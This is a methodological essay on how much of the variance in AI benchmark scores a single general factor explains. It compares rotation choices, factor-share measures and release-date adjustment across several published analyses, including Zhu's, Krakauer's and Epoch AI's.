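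Similar disagreements appear in other AI data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance in its data, yet parallel analysis keeps up to three. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied several rules for choosing the number of factors to the same eight benchmarks. Parallel analysis based on principal components kept two factors, while the version based on common factors kept three. The paper concludes only that there are at least two factors. According to the paper, the principal-component version tends to keep too few factors, but Cosemans and colleagues chose it because earlier studies had often found it more accurate.

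*Effective dimensionality* does not require a cut-off. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculate it by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The result is 1 if one component has all the variance and $p$ if all components are equal. They found 1.7 for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Zhu's eigenvalues give about 1.6. A large first eigenvalue dominates the calculation, so the result mostly restates PC1's share. Sha and Zhao advise against reading it as a literal count of abilities.

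Zhu also grouped the benchmarks by their correlations, without a factor model. Ten of the twelve fell into one block, while τ²-Bench and IFBench branched off separately. This supports a dominant common dimension and suggests that the smaller differences lie in those two benchmarks.

### Why the 74.5 percent is too low

In Zhu's results, PC1 accounts for 79.4 percent of the total variance, but the first factor accounts for only 74.5 percent of the common variance. Removing specific variance should raise a dominant dimension's share, because specific variance mostly belongs to the other components. The likely explanation for the lower figure is how the software oriented the first factor.

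#### Rotation

The common-factor model doesn't determine the direction of its factors. An analyst can turn the axes together, like turning the grid on a map, and the new loadings will reproduce exactly the same correlations. Suppose two coding tests and two maths tests have these loadings on two uncorrelated factors:

| Test | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
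|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Coding 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Maths 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Maths 2 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| **Sum of squares** | **2.56** | **0.64** | **1.60** | **1.60** |

Before rotation, factor 1 is a general factor with 80 percent of the common variance. After a 45-degree rotation, the two factors are a coding factor and a maths factor, with 50 percent each. Both versions give a correlation of 0.80 between tests of the same subject and 0.48 between tests of different subjects, so they fit the data equally well.

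A first-factor share is therefore meaningful only if the analyst says how they chose the axes. The natural choice for measuring dominance is the *largest axis*, the direction that accounts for more of the common variance than any other, as in the "before" columns.

Analysts often rotate factors to make them easier to interpret. Zhu used *oblimin*, a rotation that lets the factors correlate, to study which benchmarks group together. When factors correlate, their sums of squared loadings no longer add up to the common variance, so Zhu calculated the 74.5 percent before rotation. But even before rotation, the first maximum-likelihood factor doesn't necessarily lie along the axis that explains the most variance.

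#### The maximum-likelihood convention

The usual convention, which the Python statistics package statsmodels also uses, requires $\Lambda^\top\Psi^{-1}\Lambda$ to be diagonal. In effect, it divides each squared loading by the benchmark's specific variance before choosing the first direction, so benchmarks with little specific variance have the most influence.

Zhu used the package factor_analyzer, whose default settings allow a specific variance as low as 0.005. The average in Zhu's solution is 0.13, so a benchmark at the minimum would count about 26 times as much as one with the average variance. The first factor would then almost coincide with that benchmark.

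In the four-test example, suppose the first coding test had almost no specific variance but kept its position relative to the two factors. The largest axis would still account for 80 percent of the common variance, but the first maximum-likelihood factor would line up with that test and account for only about 70 percent.

Something like this may have happened in Zhu's data. If the factor coincided with one benchmark, that benchmark's loading would be 1, and every other benchmark's loading would equal its correlation with that one. If those eleven correlations were all 0.79, the sum of squared loadings would be $1+11\times0.79^2$, or 7.87, close to Zhu's 7.79. The match is only suggestive, and confirming this explanation would require the twelve specific variances.

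#### Calculating the share along the largest axis

Zhu doesn't calculate the share along the largest axis, but the published numbers are enough to estimate it, assuming that the three-factor model reproduces the observed correlations.

1. The communalities add up to 10.45, so the specific variances add up to 12 − 10.45, or 1.55.
2. The variance along PC1 is 9.53. Some of it is specific variance, namely $\sum_j\psi_j v_j^2$, where $\psi_j$ is benchmark $j$'s specific variance and $v_j$ is its PC1 weight.
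3. PC1 explains $9.53\,v_j^2$ of benchmark $j$'s variance. A benchmark has a total variance of 1, so no squared weight can exceed 1/9.53, or 0.105.
4. The specific variance along PC1 is therefore at most 1.55 × 0.105, or 0.16.
5. At least 9.53 − 0.16, or 9.37, must be common variance. The largest axis of the common part has at least this much.

The largest axis therefore accounts for at least 9.37/10.45, or about 90 percent, of the common variance. It can't account for more than 9.53/10.45, or about 91 percent, because removing specific variance can't increase the variance in any direction.

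The assumption of a good fit is probably close to right. The three-factor model would have to underestimate the 66 correlations by about 0.14 on average for 7.79 to be the largest axis, and maximum likelihood with three factors is unlikely to leave an error that large and consistent.

#### Zhu's robustness checks

The 90 percent figure also makes better sense of Zhu's other results:

| Data | First-factor share |
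|---|---|
| 96 configurations, raw scores, as Zhu reported | 74.5% |
| The same data, along the largest axis | about 90% |
| One row per base model | 90.2% |
| Logit scores | 91.8% |
| Ranks | 94.5% |

Keeping one row per base model removed seven of the 96 rows, but the reported share rose by almost 16 points. Removing so few rows could hardly change the correlations that much, but it could easily change which benchmark had the smallest specific variance, which would rotate the first factor. Most of the apparent gain from logits and ranks also disappears when the raw data are measured along the largest axis. The other three shares could be higher along their own largest axes, but not lower.

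Zhu noticed a symptom of the same problem. The leading direction of the maximum-likelihood solution was "weakly determined", so different computers could give slightly different first factors. PC1 can't be the source of this instability, because its eigenvalue is ten times the next one, which makes its direction stable. A first factor that depends on a few tiny specific variances would be much less stable, and it could also predict other benchmarks poorly, as Zhu's did.

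The 74.5 percent is better understood as the share along a different axis, though Zhu calls it conservative because the alternative analyses gave higher figures. The first factor exceeds 50 percent either way, as predicted, but about 90 percent is the better estimate of how much common variance one dimension can summarise. Zhu used the same method to calculate the share after adjusting for release date, so any difference between that share and the 74.5 percent could be partly due to the axis rotating.

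## How large the first factor is in other published analyses

Published estimates of the size of the first dimension of benchmark scores range from 33 to 97 percent, and researchers have kept between one and eight factors. The percentages measure different things, so the underlying data differ much less than these ranges suggest.

### Two percentages from one leaderboard

The Danoliterate benchmark tests language models in Danish on eight tasks, such as answering questions from the Danish citizenship test and summarising news articles. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, analysed the scores of 83 models and found that PC1 accounted for 75 percent of the variance. In their factor analysis of the same scores, the first factor accounted for 93 percent and the second for the other 7 percent.

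The two factors' shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves nothing for noise or for skills specific to one task. The 93 percent must therefore be a share of common variance, while the 75 percent is a share of total variance. The abstract gives the factor's share as 95 percent of "performance variance", which a reader could easily take to mean total variance.

Krakauer compares two different measures when he calls his result consistent with Ilić and Gignac's. His 90 percent is PC1's share of total variance in five benchmarks. Their 66 percent is a general factor's share of total variance, estimated separately from a second factor and specific variance.

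We can put most of these studies on one scale, because PC1 has at least as much variance as an equally weighted sum of the benchmarks. If $\bar r$ is the average correlation between $p$ benchmarks, then

$$\text{PC1's share of total variance}\;\ge\;\frac{1+(p-1)\,\bar r}{p}$$

The twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's data had an average correlation of 0.73, so PC1 explains at least 75 percent of the variance. Krakauer's figure is still higher, but by at most 15 points instead of 24.

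*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also fits this range. It reports a common factor that explains 75 percent of total variance, so PC1 would explain at least as much. The paper used *principal axis factoring*, which finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, without assuming normally distributed scores. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The 75 percent agrees well with the 79 percent for PC1 in Zhu's data, but both studies used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so the two results are only partly independent.

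### Three factors in 2023

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different conclusion using older models. They analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which identifies the point beyond which more factors add complexity but barely improve the fit. This gave three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The factors accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of total variance respectively.

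The 33 percent understates how much of the differences a single dimension would summarise, because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors with oblimin. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so PC1 must account for at least 58 percent of the variance in the same table. The three factors also correlate with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51.

The evidence for exactly three factors is weak, because the analysis had almost as many tasks as models and the three-factor solution fitted poorly. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, found nearly the same groups of tasks, but it used the same 29 models.

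The reasoning factor depends heavily on two of those models, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, which score 3.58 and 3.11 on a scale with an average of 0. The next best model scores 1.04, and most of the others score below 0. In the published scores, these two models contribute 78 percent of the variance on that factor. They were among the few large models in the set trained to follow instructions, so the factor may largely separate these two from the rest.

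The language-modelling factor is easier to explain. Instruction-trained models scored higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). This makes sense because instruction training teaches a model to answer requests rather than continue ordinary text. None of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's data tests next-word prediction, so this factor could not have appeared there.

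### Why one factor fitted poorly

Ilić and Gignac used many more models. They downloaded scores for 3,862 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and their benchmark results, and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model didn't reproduce the correlations well. Its Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit, was 0.814, below the 0.95 they required. A model with two correlated factors reached only 0.870 and gave the common-sense test HellaSwag a loading of 1.07, a sign that the solution was unstable.

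The model that finally fitted had a general factor behind all twelve tests and a smaller factor behind the tests of knowledge and reading. It also allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. This raised the index to 0.977. Ilić and Gignac added the third pair after checking where the model fitted badly, so they partly tailored it to these data.

The failure of the one-factor model reflects the choice of tests more than the number of broad abilities the models have. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and US history correlated with European history at 0.97. One factor can't easily reproduce correlations that high alongside others as low as 0.35, and with 591 models even small errors in fit are easy to detect.

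The general factor was still much larger than the other factor. Its squared loadings add up to 7.87, while those of the smaller factor add up to at least 1.5 (six tests load on it, with an average loading of 0.50). The general factor therefore accounts for at most 84 percent of the variance the two factors explain together.

Ilić and Gignac compare the 66 percent of variance their general factor explains with the 40 to 50 percent typical in people. Part of the gap comes from test length. Half of their tests had at least 300 questions, which removes much of the noise that weakens correlations between human tests. The average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63 among the six shortest tests, which is still higher than the usual figure for people.

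### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept the most factors, eight, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, averaged each score over three prompts, and used principal axis factoring. They labelled the factors with the help of language models, and the labels include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

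They chose the number of factors with the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors account for 85 percent of the variance. Neither is a good test of whether one dimension dominates. Suppose a single factor produced all the correlations among 44 tasks, and every pair correlated at 0.5. PC1 would account for 51 percent of the variance and each of the other 43 components for about 1 percent. An analyst would need 31 components to reach 85 percent, even though there was only one common factor.

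The Kaiser rule would handle that example correctly with an unlimited number of models, but with only 60, noise can push extra eigenvalues above 1. If one real factor accounted for half the variance in 44 tasks, a rough calculation gives six or seven of these extra eigenvalues, for a total of seven or eight factors. The calculation assumes that the tasks have similar specific variances and that the models are independent, so it doesn't show that the extra factors are noise, only that the Kaiser rule couldn't have excluded that possibility.

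The stability checks are better evidence for the eight factors. When Maimon and colleagues left out 30 percent of the models, the direction of every factor changed by less than 14 degrees. Factors that reflected only noise would probably have changed more. Some factors are also clearly meaningful. Seven tests of reading or summarising documents have loadings of 0.80 or more on the same factor, and one would expect such tests to have something in common.

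Other factors are harder to interpret. The strongest positive loading on "social and ethical judgment" is only 0.38, which corresponds to 14 percent of that task's variance. MMLU's largest loading, 0.64, is on a factor labelled "fine-grained entailment and token bias". Maimon and colleagues describe using eight factors as a balance between statistical support and interpretability, and don't claim eight is the only correct number.

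Eight factors are also compatible with a large first dimension. The loadings look rotated, with most tasks loading strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest, so a general factor could be spread across all eight. Maimon and colleagues' comparison with Chatbot Arena suggests a general dimension. Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. For the 13 models on both lists, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, 0.86, which Maimon and colleagues attribute to a few tasks that happen to resemble what Arena voters reward. The skill scores may still be useful for comparing two models with similar averages.

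### Epoch AI's two analyses

Epoch AI's study of rank correlations gives a rough idea of how much similar benchmarks share beyond a general dimension. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and kept only those for which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Epoch AI swaps these two values in its description of the method, probably by mistake, since it calls correlations across categories "nearly as high" as those within them in its summary. The number of benchmarks is uncertain because Epoch AI gives both 15 and 17.

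If each benchmark measured a general ability, a category ability and something specific to that benchmark, these medians would imply that general ability explained 68 percent of its variance and category ability 11 percent. General ability would then account for 86 percent of the common variance. These estimates are rough because the "other" category mixes different kinds of benchmarks and some correlations are based on very few models.

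An overall correlation of 0.73 also implies that PC1 would account for about 75 percent of the variance in the ranks. But when Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on its benchmark data, the first component captured only about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were fairly even, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

The figure is lower partly because the component analysis covers a wider range of benchmarks, including tests of video understanding and of operating a desktop computer. It doesn't require every pair of benchmarks to have five models in common, so it can include specialised ones that few models have taken.

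Filling in missing scores may be another reason. Copying scores from similar models usually makes benchmarks look more correlated than they are, but it can do the opposite when only strong models have scores on a benchmark. Suppose that only the four invented models from 2025 had coding scores. Model E would be the closest match for both A and B, the two weakest models, so each would receive E's coding score of 66. A and B would then tie for the best coding score, and the correlation between knowledge and coding would fall from 0.96 to −0.47. Averaging the scores of the five most similar models doesn't solve this if all five are strong. Epoch AI's data could have this problem, because older models often have no scores on the newer benchmarks.

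#### The Claude component

The second component in this analysis is smaller but easy to recognise. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a computer game | 0.33 |
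| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it does better at the first four than its general level predicts, and worse at the last three. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on tasks in which a model acts on a computer.

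Epoch AI calls the component borderline on parallel analysis. As with Zhu's second factor, this may understate its strength, since random data with one factor as large as the first component would set a threshold only about half as high. But the method used to fill in missing scores may have strengthened the pattern. A Claude model's closest matches are often other Claude models, so their shared strengths can carry over into the filled-in scores.

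### The results side by side

The last two columns of this table give PC1's share of total variance, where the published numbers allow an estimate, and the number of factors each analysis kept.

| Analysis | Models × benchmarks | Published figure | Kind of share | PC1's part of total variance | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 × 5 | 90% | PC1, of total variance | 90% | 1 |
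| Zhu | 96 × 12 | 74.5% (about 90% along the largest axis) | First factor, of common variance | 79% | 1 |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 × 8 | 93% | First factor, of common variance | 75% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 × 10 | 75% | Single common factor, of total variance | at least 75% | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | 65.6% | General factor, of total variance | at least 75% | 1 general and 1 smaller |
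| Epoch AI, correlations | 15 or 17 benchmarks | 0.73 | Median rank correlation, not a share | about 75% | – |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | 33% | Largest rotated factor, of total variance | at least 58% | 3 |
| Epoch AI, components | 18 or more benchmarks | about 50% | PC1, of total variance | about 50% | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | – | Rotated factors | – | 8 |

On the common scale, PC1 is around 75 percent or higher in six of the eight analyses with an estimate. It is lower in Burnell and colleagues' study of early models and Epoch AI's component analysis, which cover many tasks or unusually varied ones.

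The size of the first factor depends on the choice of benchmarks, even when the models stay the same. Holm and colleagues also analysed ScandEval, a set of language tests, for 199 models. The first factor explained 88 percent of the common variance in the eight Danish tests but 77 percent in all 24 tests, which cover several languages. A leaderboard with a single kind of test will therefore tend to produce a larger first factor than a leaderboard with a broad range of tests.

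An analysis needs several similar tests to separate a smaller factor from the specific variance of one benchmark. Maimon and colleagues had seven document tasks, so a document factor could appear. Zhu's data include only one benchmark for reasoning over long documents, so anything particular to that benchmark counts as specific variance.

The number of models also affects how many factors an analysis keeps. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Holm and colleagues found that the first factor explained 97 percent of the common variance, yet parallel analysis kept two factors. With 2,859 models, even a very small second factor can be distinguished from chance. The number of factors kept is therefore a poor guide to how dominant the first one is.

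Familiar benchmarks can't show how well a general factor would explain scores on very different tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave ten models three tests adapted from human psychology: pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game with changing rules. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation for the picture puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is only a reason to test more unusual tasks.

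### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number based on dozens of benchmarks. Its purpose is to compare models that have never taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

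- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 33 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for GPT-5. With a difficulty of 2.5, the predictions fall to 10 and 61 percent.

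Taking the logit of both sides shows how this relates to factor analysis:

$$\operatorname{logit}\big(\text{score}(m,b)\big)=\alpha_b\,C_m-\alpha_b\,D_b$$

This is a one-factor model of logit scores. Capability is a model's position on the factor, and the slope corresponds to a loading. The formula has only one number for each model, so it must predict the same order of models on every benchmark with a positive slope. It would give model E, the invented model with uneven scores, a middling capability and treat the unevenness as prediction error.

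The single dimension is therefore an assumption of the index, not a finding. Ho and colleagues chose one number for simplicity and accept that it can't fully capture a model's capabilities.

#### What a good fit can show

The assumption would still have failed badly if benchmarks were largely unrelated, because no single number would then predict a model's scores on many of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

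These results show that the benchmarks are related, but not whether one dimension explains the scores better than two. If models had two abilities that usually improved together, a single number would still predict most scores, as in the invented leaderboard.

The fit also looks somewhat better than it should, because the formula was estimated from the same scores it is predicting. The formula has about 250 adjustable numbers, one for every five scores. Ho and colleagues limited this problem by penalizing large estimates, but only scores left out of the fitting would show how well the formula predicts new results. The median rank correlation of 0.90 that Epoch AI reports between the index and its benchmarks is also partly circular, because each of those benchmarks helps determine the index.

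The prediction errors are more informative about a second dimension. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This pattern resembles the Claude component, which reflects strength at acting on a computer and weakness with images. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula only to existing scores, so filling in missing scores can't fully explain the Claude component. However, the two analyses draw on the same database.

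#### A version with four dimensions

A Bayesian version of the index from 2026 gives each model four numbers instead of one. They roughly represent performance on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. The analysis also includes several groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. It predicted each score from the others much better than a version with one dimension did.

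That advantage doesn't show that the models differ from each other in four abilities. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse. One number can't describe both patterns, so describing people and models together requires a second dimension, even if one dimension would be enough for the models alone.

The data are also insufficient to determine how many axes there are or what they mean. Scores fill only 6 percent of the table, and repeated runs reached different solutions until the analysis added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Fitting three axes still gave conflicting solutions with these assumptions. The axis for older question-answering tests is especially doubtful, because no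 current frontier model has been tested on the benchmarks that define it.

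## Removing the release-date trend

In most published analyses, the first dimension accounts for about three quarters of the variance in benchmark scores. But the models came out over several years, so some of that variance comes from differences between older and newer models. *Date adjustment* subtracts the scores that release date predicts and repeats the analysis on the residuals.

Krakauer and Zhu both removed the release-date trend for frontier models, and both still found one dominant dimension. It is harder to say how much of the original dimension follows release date, because the three ways to measure this can give very different numbers.

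### How date adjustment works

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each benchmark, fit a straight line that predicts a model's score from its release date.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual score to get the residual.
3. Standardise the residuals, so that each benchmark again has a variance of 1.
4. Calculate the correlations between the residuals and repeat the component or factor analysis.

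The residuals of two benchmarks correlate if the models that beat the trend on one tend to beat it on the other.

We can also calculate the adjusted correlation directly:

$$r'_{xy}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the original correlation between benchmarks $x$ and $y$, and $r_{xd}$ and $r_{yd}$ are their correlations with release date. The numerator subtracts the correlation the two benchmarks would have if only release date connected them. The denominator rescales the result because the residuals vary less than the original scores.

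In the invented leaderboard, models A and B lie on the fitted lines, so the adjusted correlations come entirely from the four 2025 models and equal the correlations among them. Removing the trend lowers PC1's share of the variance from 96 to 42 percent.

### Three measures of the release-date effect

Someone who claims that "half of the general factor is just release date" could mean any of these:

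- **The R² of the factor scores.** Release date predicts half of the variance in the models' positions on the factor.
- **The common variance removed.** Half of the variance that the benchmarks share disappears after date adjustment.
- **The fall in the first dimension's share.** The first dimension accounts for a much smaller percentage of the variance after adjustment than before.

A simplified leaderboard shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that it has $p$ benchmarks, that every pair has the same correlation $r$, and that release date accounts for the same proportion $q$ of the variance in each benchmark. If scores rise with time, each benchmark's correlation with date is $\sqrt{q}$, and the adjusted correlation becomes

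$$r'=\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

PC1's share of total variance is $(1+(p-1)r)/p$ before adjustment. The same formula gives the share after adjustment, with $r'$ in place of $r$.

If twelve benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.79, as in Zhu's data, and release date accounts for half of the variance in each, the adjusted correlation is 0.29/0.50, or 0.58. PC1's share of the variance falls from 81 to 62 percent.

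The other two measures are much larger. If one common factor produces the correlations, each benchmark shares 79 percent of its variance with the others. Release date removes 50 of those 79 points, or 63 percent of the common variance. The R² of the PC1 scores is almost the same:

$$R^2_{\text{PC1}}=\frac{pq}{1+(p-1)r}=\frac{12\times0.5}{9.69}=0.62$$

Adjusting for release date cuts PC1's variance from 9.7 units to 3.7, which is 38 percent of its original value. PC1's share of the total variance falls by much less, from 81 percent to 62 percent, because the total also falls, from 12 units to 6.

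The following values show what happens as release date accounts for more of the variance in each benchmark:

| Date R² of each benchmark ($q$) | Adjusted correlation | Common variance removed | PC1's share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 32% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 63% | 62% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 89% | 36% |
| 0.79 | 0 | 100% | 8% |

PC1's share of the variance stays high until release date accounts for nearly everything the benchmarks have in common, so the fall in that share is a poor measure of how much of the factor follows release date. Two more direct measures are the R² from regressing the factor scores on release date and the amount of common variance removed along with the trend.

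#### The effect of the sample

All three measures also depend on which models are in the table. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 20 points a year, and the scores of models released at the same time have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the release dates are spread evenly over one year, date accounts for 13 percent of the variance. If they are spread evenly over three years, it accounts for 57 percent, even though the benchmark and the rate of progress are the same.

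Scores will also follow release date more closely in a table that contains only the best models of their time than in one that includes ordinary releases. Epoch AI's data on its Capabilities Index include thirteen reasoning models that set successive records between September 2024 and June 2026. A straight line on release date accounts for 98 percent of the variance in their index scores. Part of this close fit is automatic, because each new record must be higher than the last.

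Other releases are far more scattered. In the same data, GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scored 161.7 on the index, and Mistral Medium 3.5, released five days later, scored 142.5. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier, that gap is about 16 months of progress.

### Krakauer's nineteen models

Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores against release date for each of his five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark.

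Removing the release-date trend lowered PC1's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent for the 19 models with complete scores. All ten correlations between the residuals were positive, and they averaged 0.71. Parallel analysis still kept the first component and rejected the second. In a version with four benchmarks and 22 models, PC1's share fell similarly, from 93 to 81 percent.

Krakauer compares the average residual correlation of 0.71 with an average of 0.82 before adjustment, but the 0.82 is probably a mistake. He gives the same average for a different set of eight benchmarks. In the five-benchmark analysis, PC1 weights every benchmark almost equally, so its 90 percent share of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.875.

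With that correction, the simplified formula reproduces his result well. Let $q$ be 0.58, near the middle of his range:

$$r'=\frac{0.875-0.58}{1-0.58}=0.70,\qquad \text{PC1's share}=\frac{1+4\times0.70}{5}=0.76$$

This is close to the 77 percent he found. By the same numbers, release date accounted for about 66 percent of the common variance (0.58/0.875) and about 64 percent of the variance in the PC1 scores (0.58/0.90).

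Release date seems to account for about two thirds of the general factor in Krakauer's data. That is much more than the difference between 90 and 77 percent, which he calls "temporal inflation", might suggest. The remaining third was still enough to keep all five benchmarks positively correlated.

Release date doesn't explain all the variation in PC1 scores. On a scale from 0 (the lowest of the 19 models) to 100 (the highest), GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 58 and Llama 2 70B Chat (July 2023) scores 0. Scores therefore don't rise with every release, although Krakauer describes the increase as monotonic.

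The individual residual correlations are imprecise because there are so few models. The lowest, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, is 0.47. If the 19 models were independent, its margin of error would run from about 0 to 0.77, but they are not fully independent because several come from the same developers.

### Zhu's test

Zhu had more models, all tested under the same conditions, and set thresholds before the analysis. These are the thresholds for the structure of the scores and the results on the 96 complete configurations:

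| Prediction | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | First factor has over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The dominant factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of the three factors | 0.505 | Yes |
| Date adjustment shrinks the factor | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor after adjustment | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four have loadings of at least 0.40, higher than on other factors | Parallel analysis keeps only one factor | No |

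The "economic" benchmarks are GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test professional work or tool use. Zhu also expected several factors to predict scores on these benchmarks better than a single index would. To confirm this, the 95 percent interval for the improvement had to exclude zero, and predictions had to improve on most of the four benchmarks.

#### The R² of 0.505

Zhu's R² measures how well release date predicts one of three correlated factors, not PC1 or the axis that explains the most shared variance. The factors come from an oblimin rotation, which spreads the general dimension across several factors. Release date could therefore predict a model's overall level more or less closely than it predicts this one factor.

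The 0.505 also comes from an S-shaped curve; a straight line gives 0.477. The plan called for an S-shaped curve but didn't give its exact form, and the archived files didn't include the code, so Zhu tried several forms until one reproduced the archived value. The straight-line figure is easier to check and more consistent with the adjustment, which also used straight lines.

#### The missed threshold

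Date adjustment lowered the first factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, a fall of 14.9 points against a threshold of 15. To measure the uncertainty, Zhu used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a sample of rows from the table and recalculates the result. The 95 percent interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall or with one twice as large as the threshold.

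Whether the fall meets the threshold also depends on what counts as a row. With one row per base model, as the original plan required, the share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2 to 66.1 percent, which would have met the threshold. Adjusting for release date also lowered the share enough, by 16.5 points, among the 58 models with known training compute. Zhu kept one row per configuration in the main analysis and reported that the threshold was missed.

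The threshold was based on a misreading of Kearns. Kearns reported that the largest factor's share fell from 72 to 41 percent, and Zhu attributed the fall to a correction for model size. But Kearns had also transformed the scores, and the share was 41 percent with transformed scores and no size correction, so the size correction had not caused the fall. Zhu acknowledges the misreading but left the threshold at 15 points because the plan had already fixed it.

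The evidence that the plan came first is also limited. According to Zhu, the file containing the plan dates from 14:18 UTC on 6 July 2026, the leaderboard snapshot from 15:17 and the first analysis file from 15:23. These times come from the computer's records, and Zhu deposited the plan publicly only afterwards. The leaderboard was already public, so even if the times are accurate, Zhu could have seen the scores before writing the plan. But someone choosing a threshold after seeing a fall of 14.9 points would have had little reason to choose 15.

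#### The fall along the largest axis

The first factor's share of the common variance falls 14.9 points after adjustment, from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but this fall is hard to interpret because the factor's orientation can change between the two analyses. Before adjustment, the largest axis accounts for about 90 percent of the common variance, rather than the reported 74.5. If the adjusted figure of 59.6 percent were right, the fall would be about 30 points, but that figure could also be too low because of the factor's orientation.

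We can make a rough correction from Zhu's published results. Rotation doesn't change the common part of the correlations, $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^\top$, so we can rebuild it from the rotated factors and find its first principal axis.

Zhu gives all the loadings after date adjustment but only two of the three factor correlations, 0.67 and 0.72. The missing one can't be far below 0.3, because the factors would then explain more than 100 percent of the variance in Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are the results for three possible values:

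| Missing factor correlation | Largest axis's share of common variance after adjustment | Fall from about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% | about 11 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | about 6 points |
| 0.7 | 88% | about 2 points |

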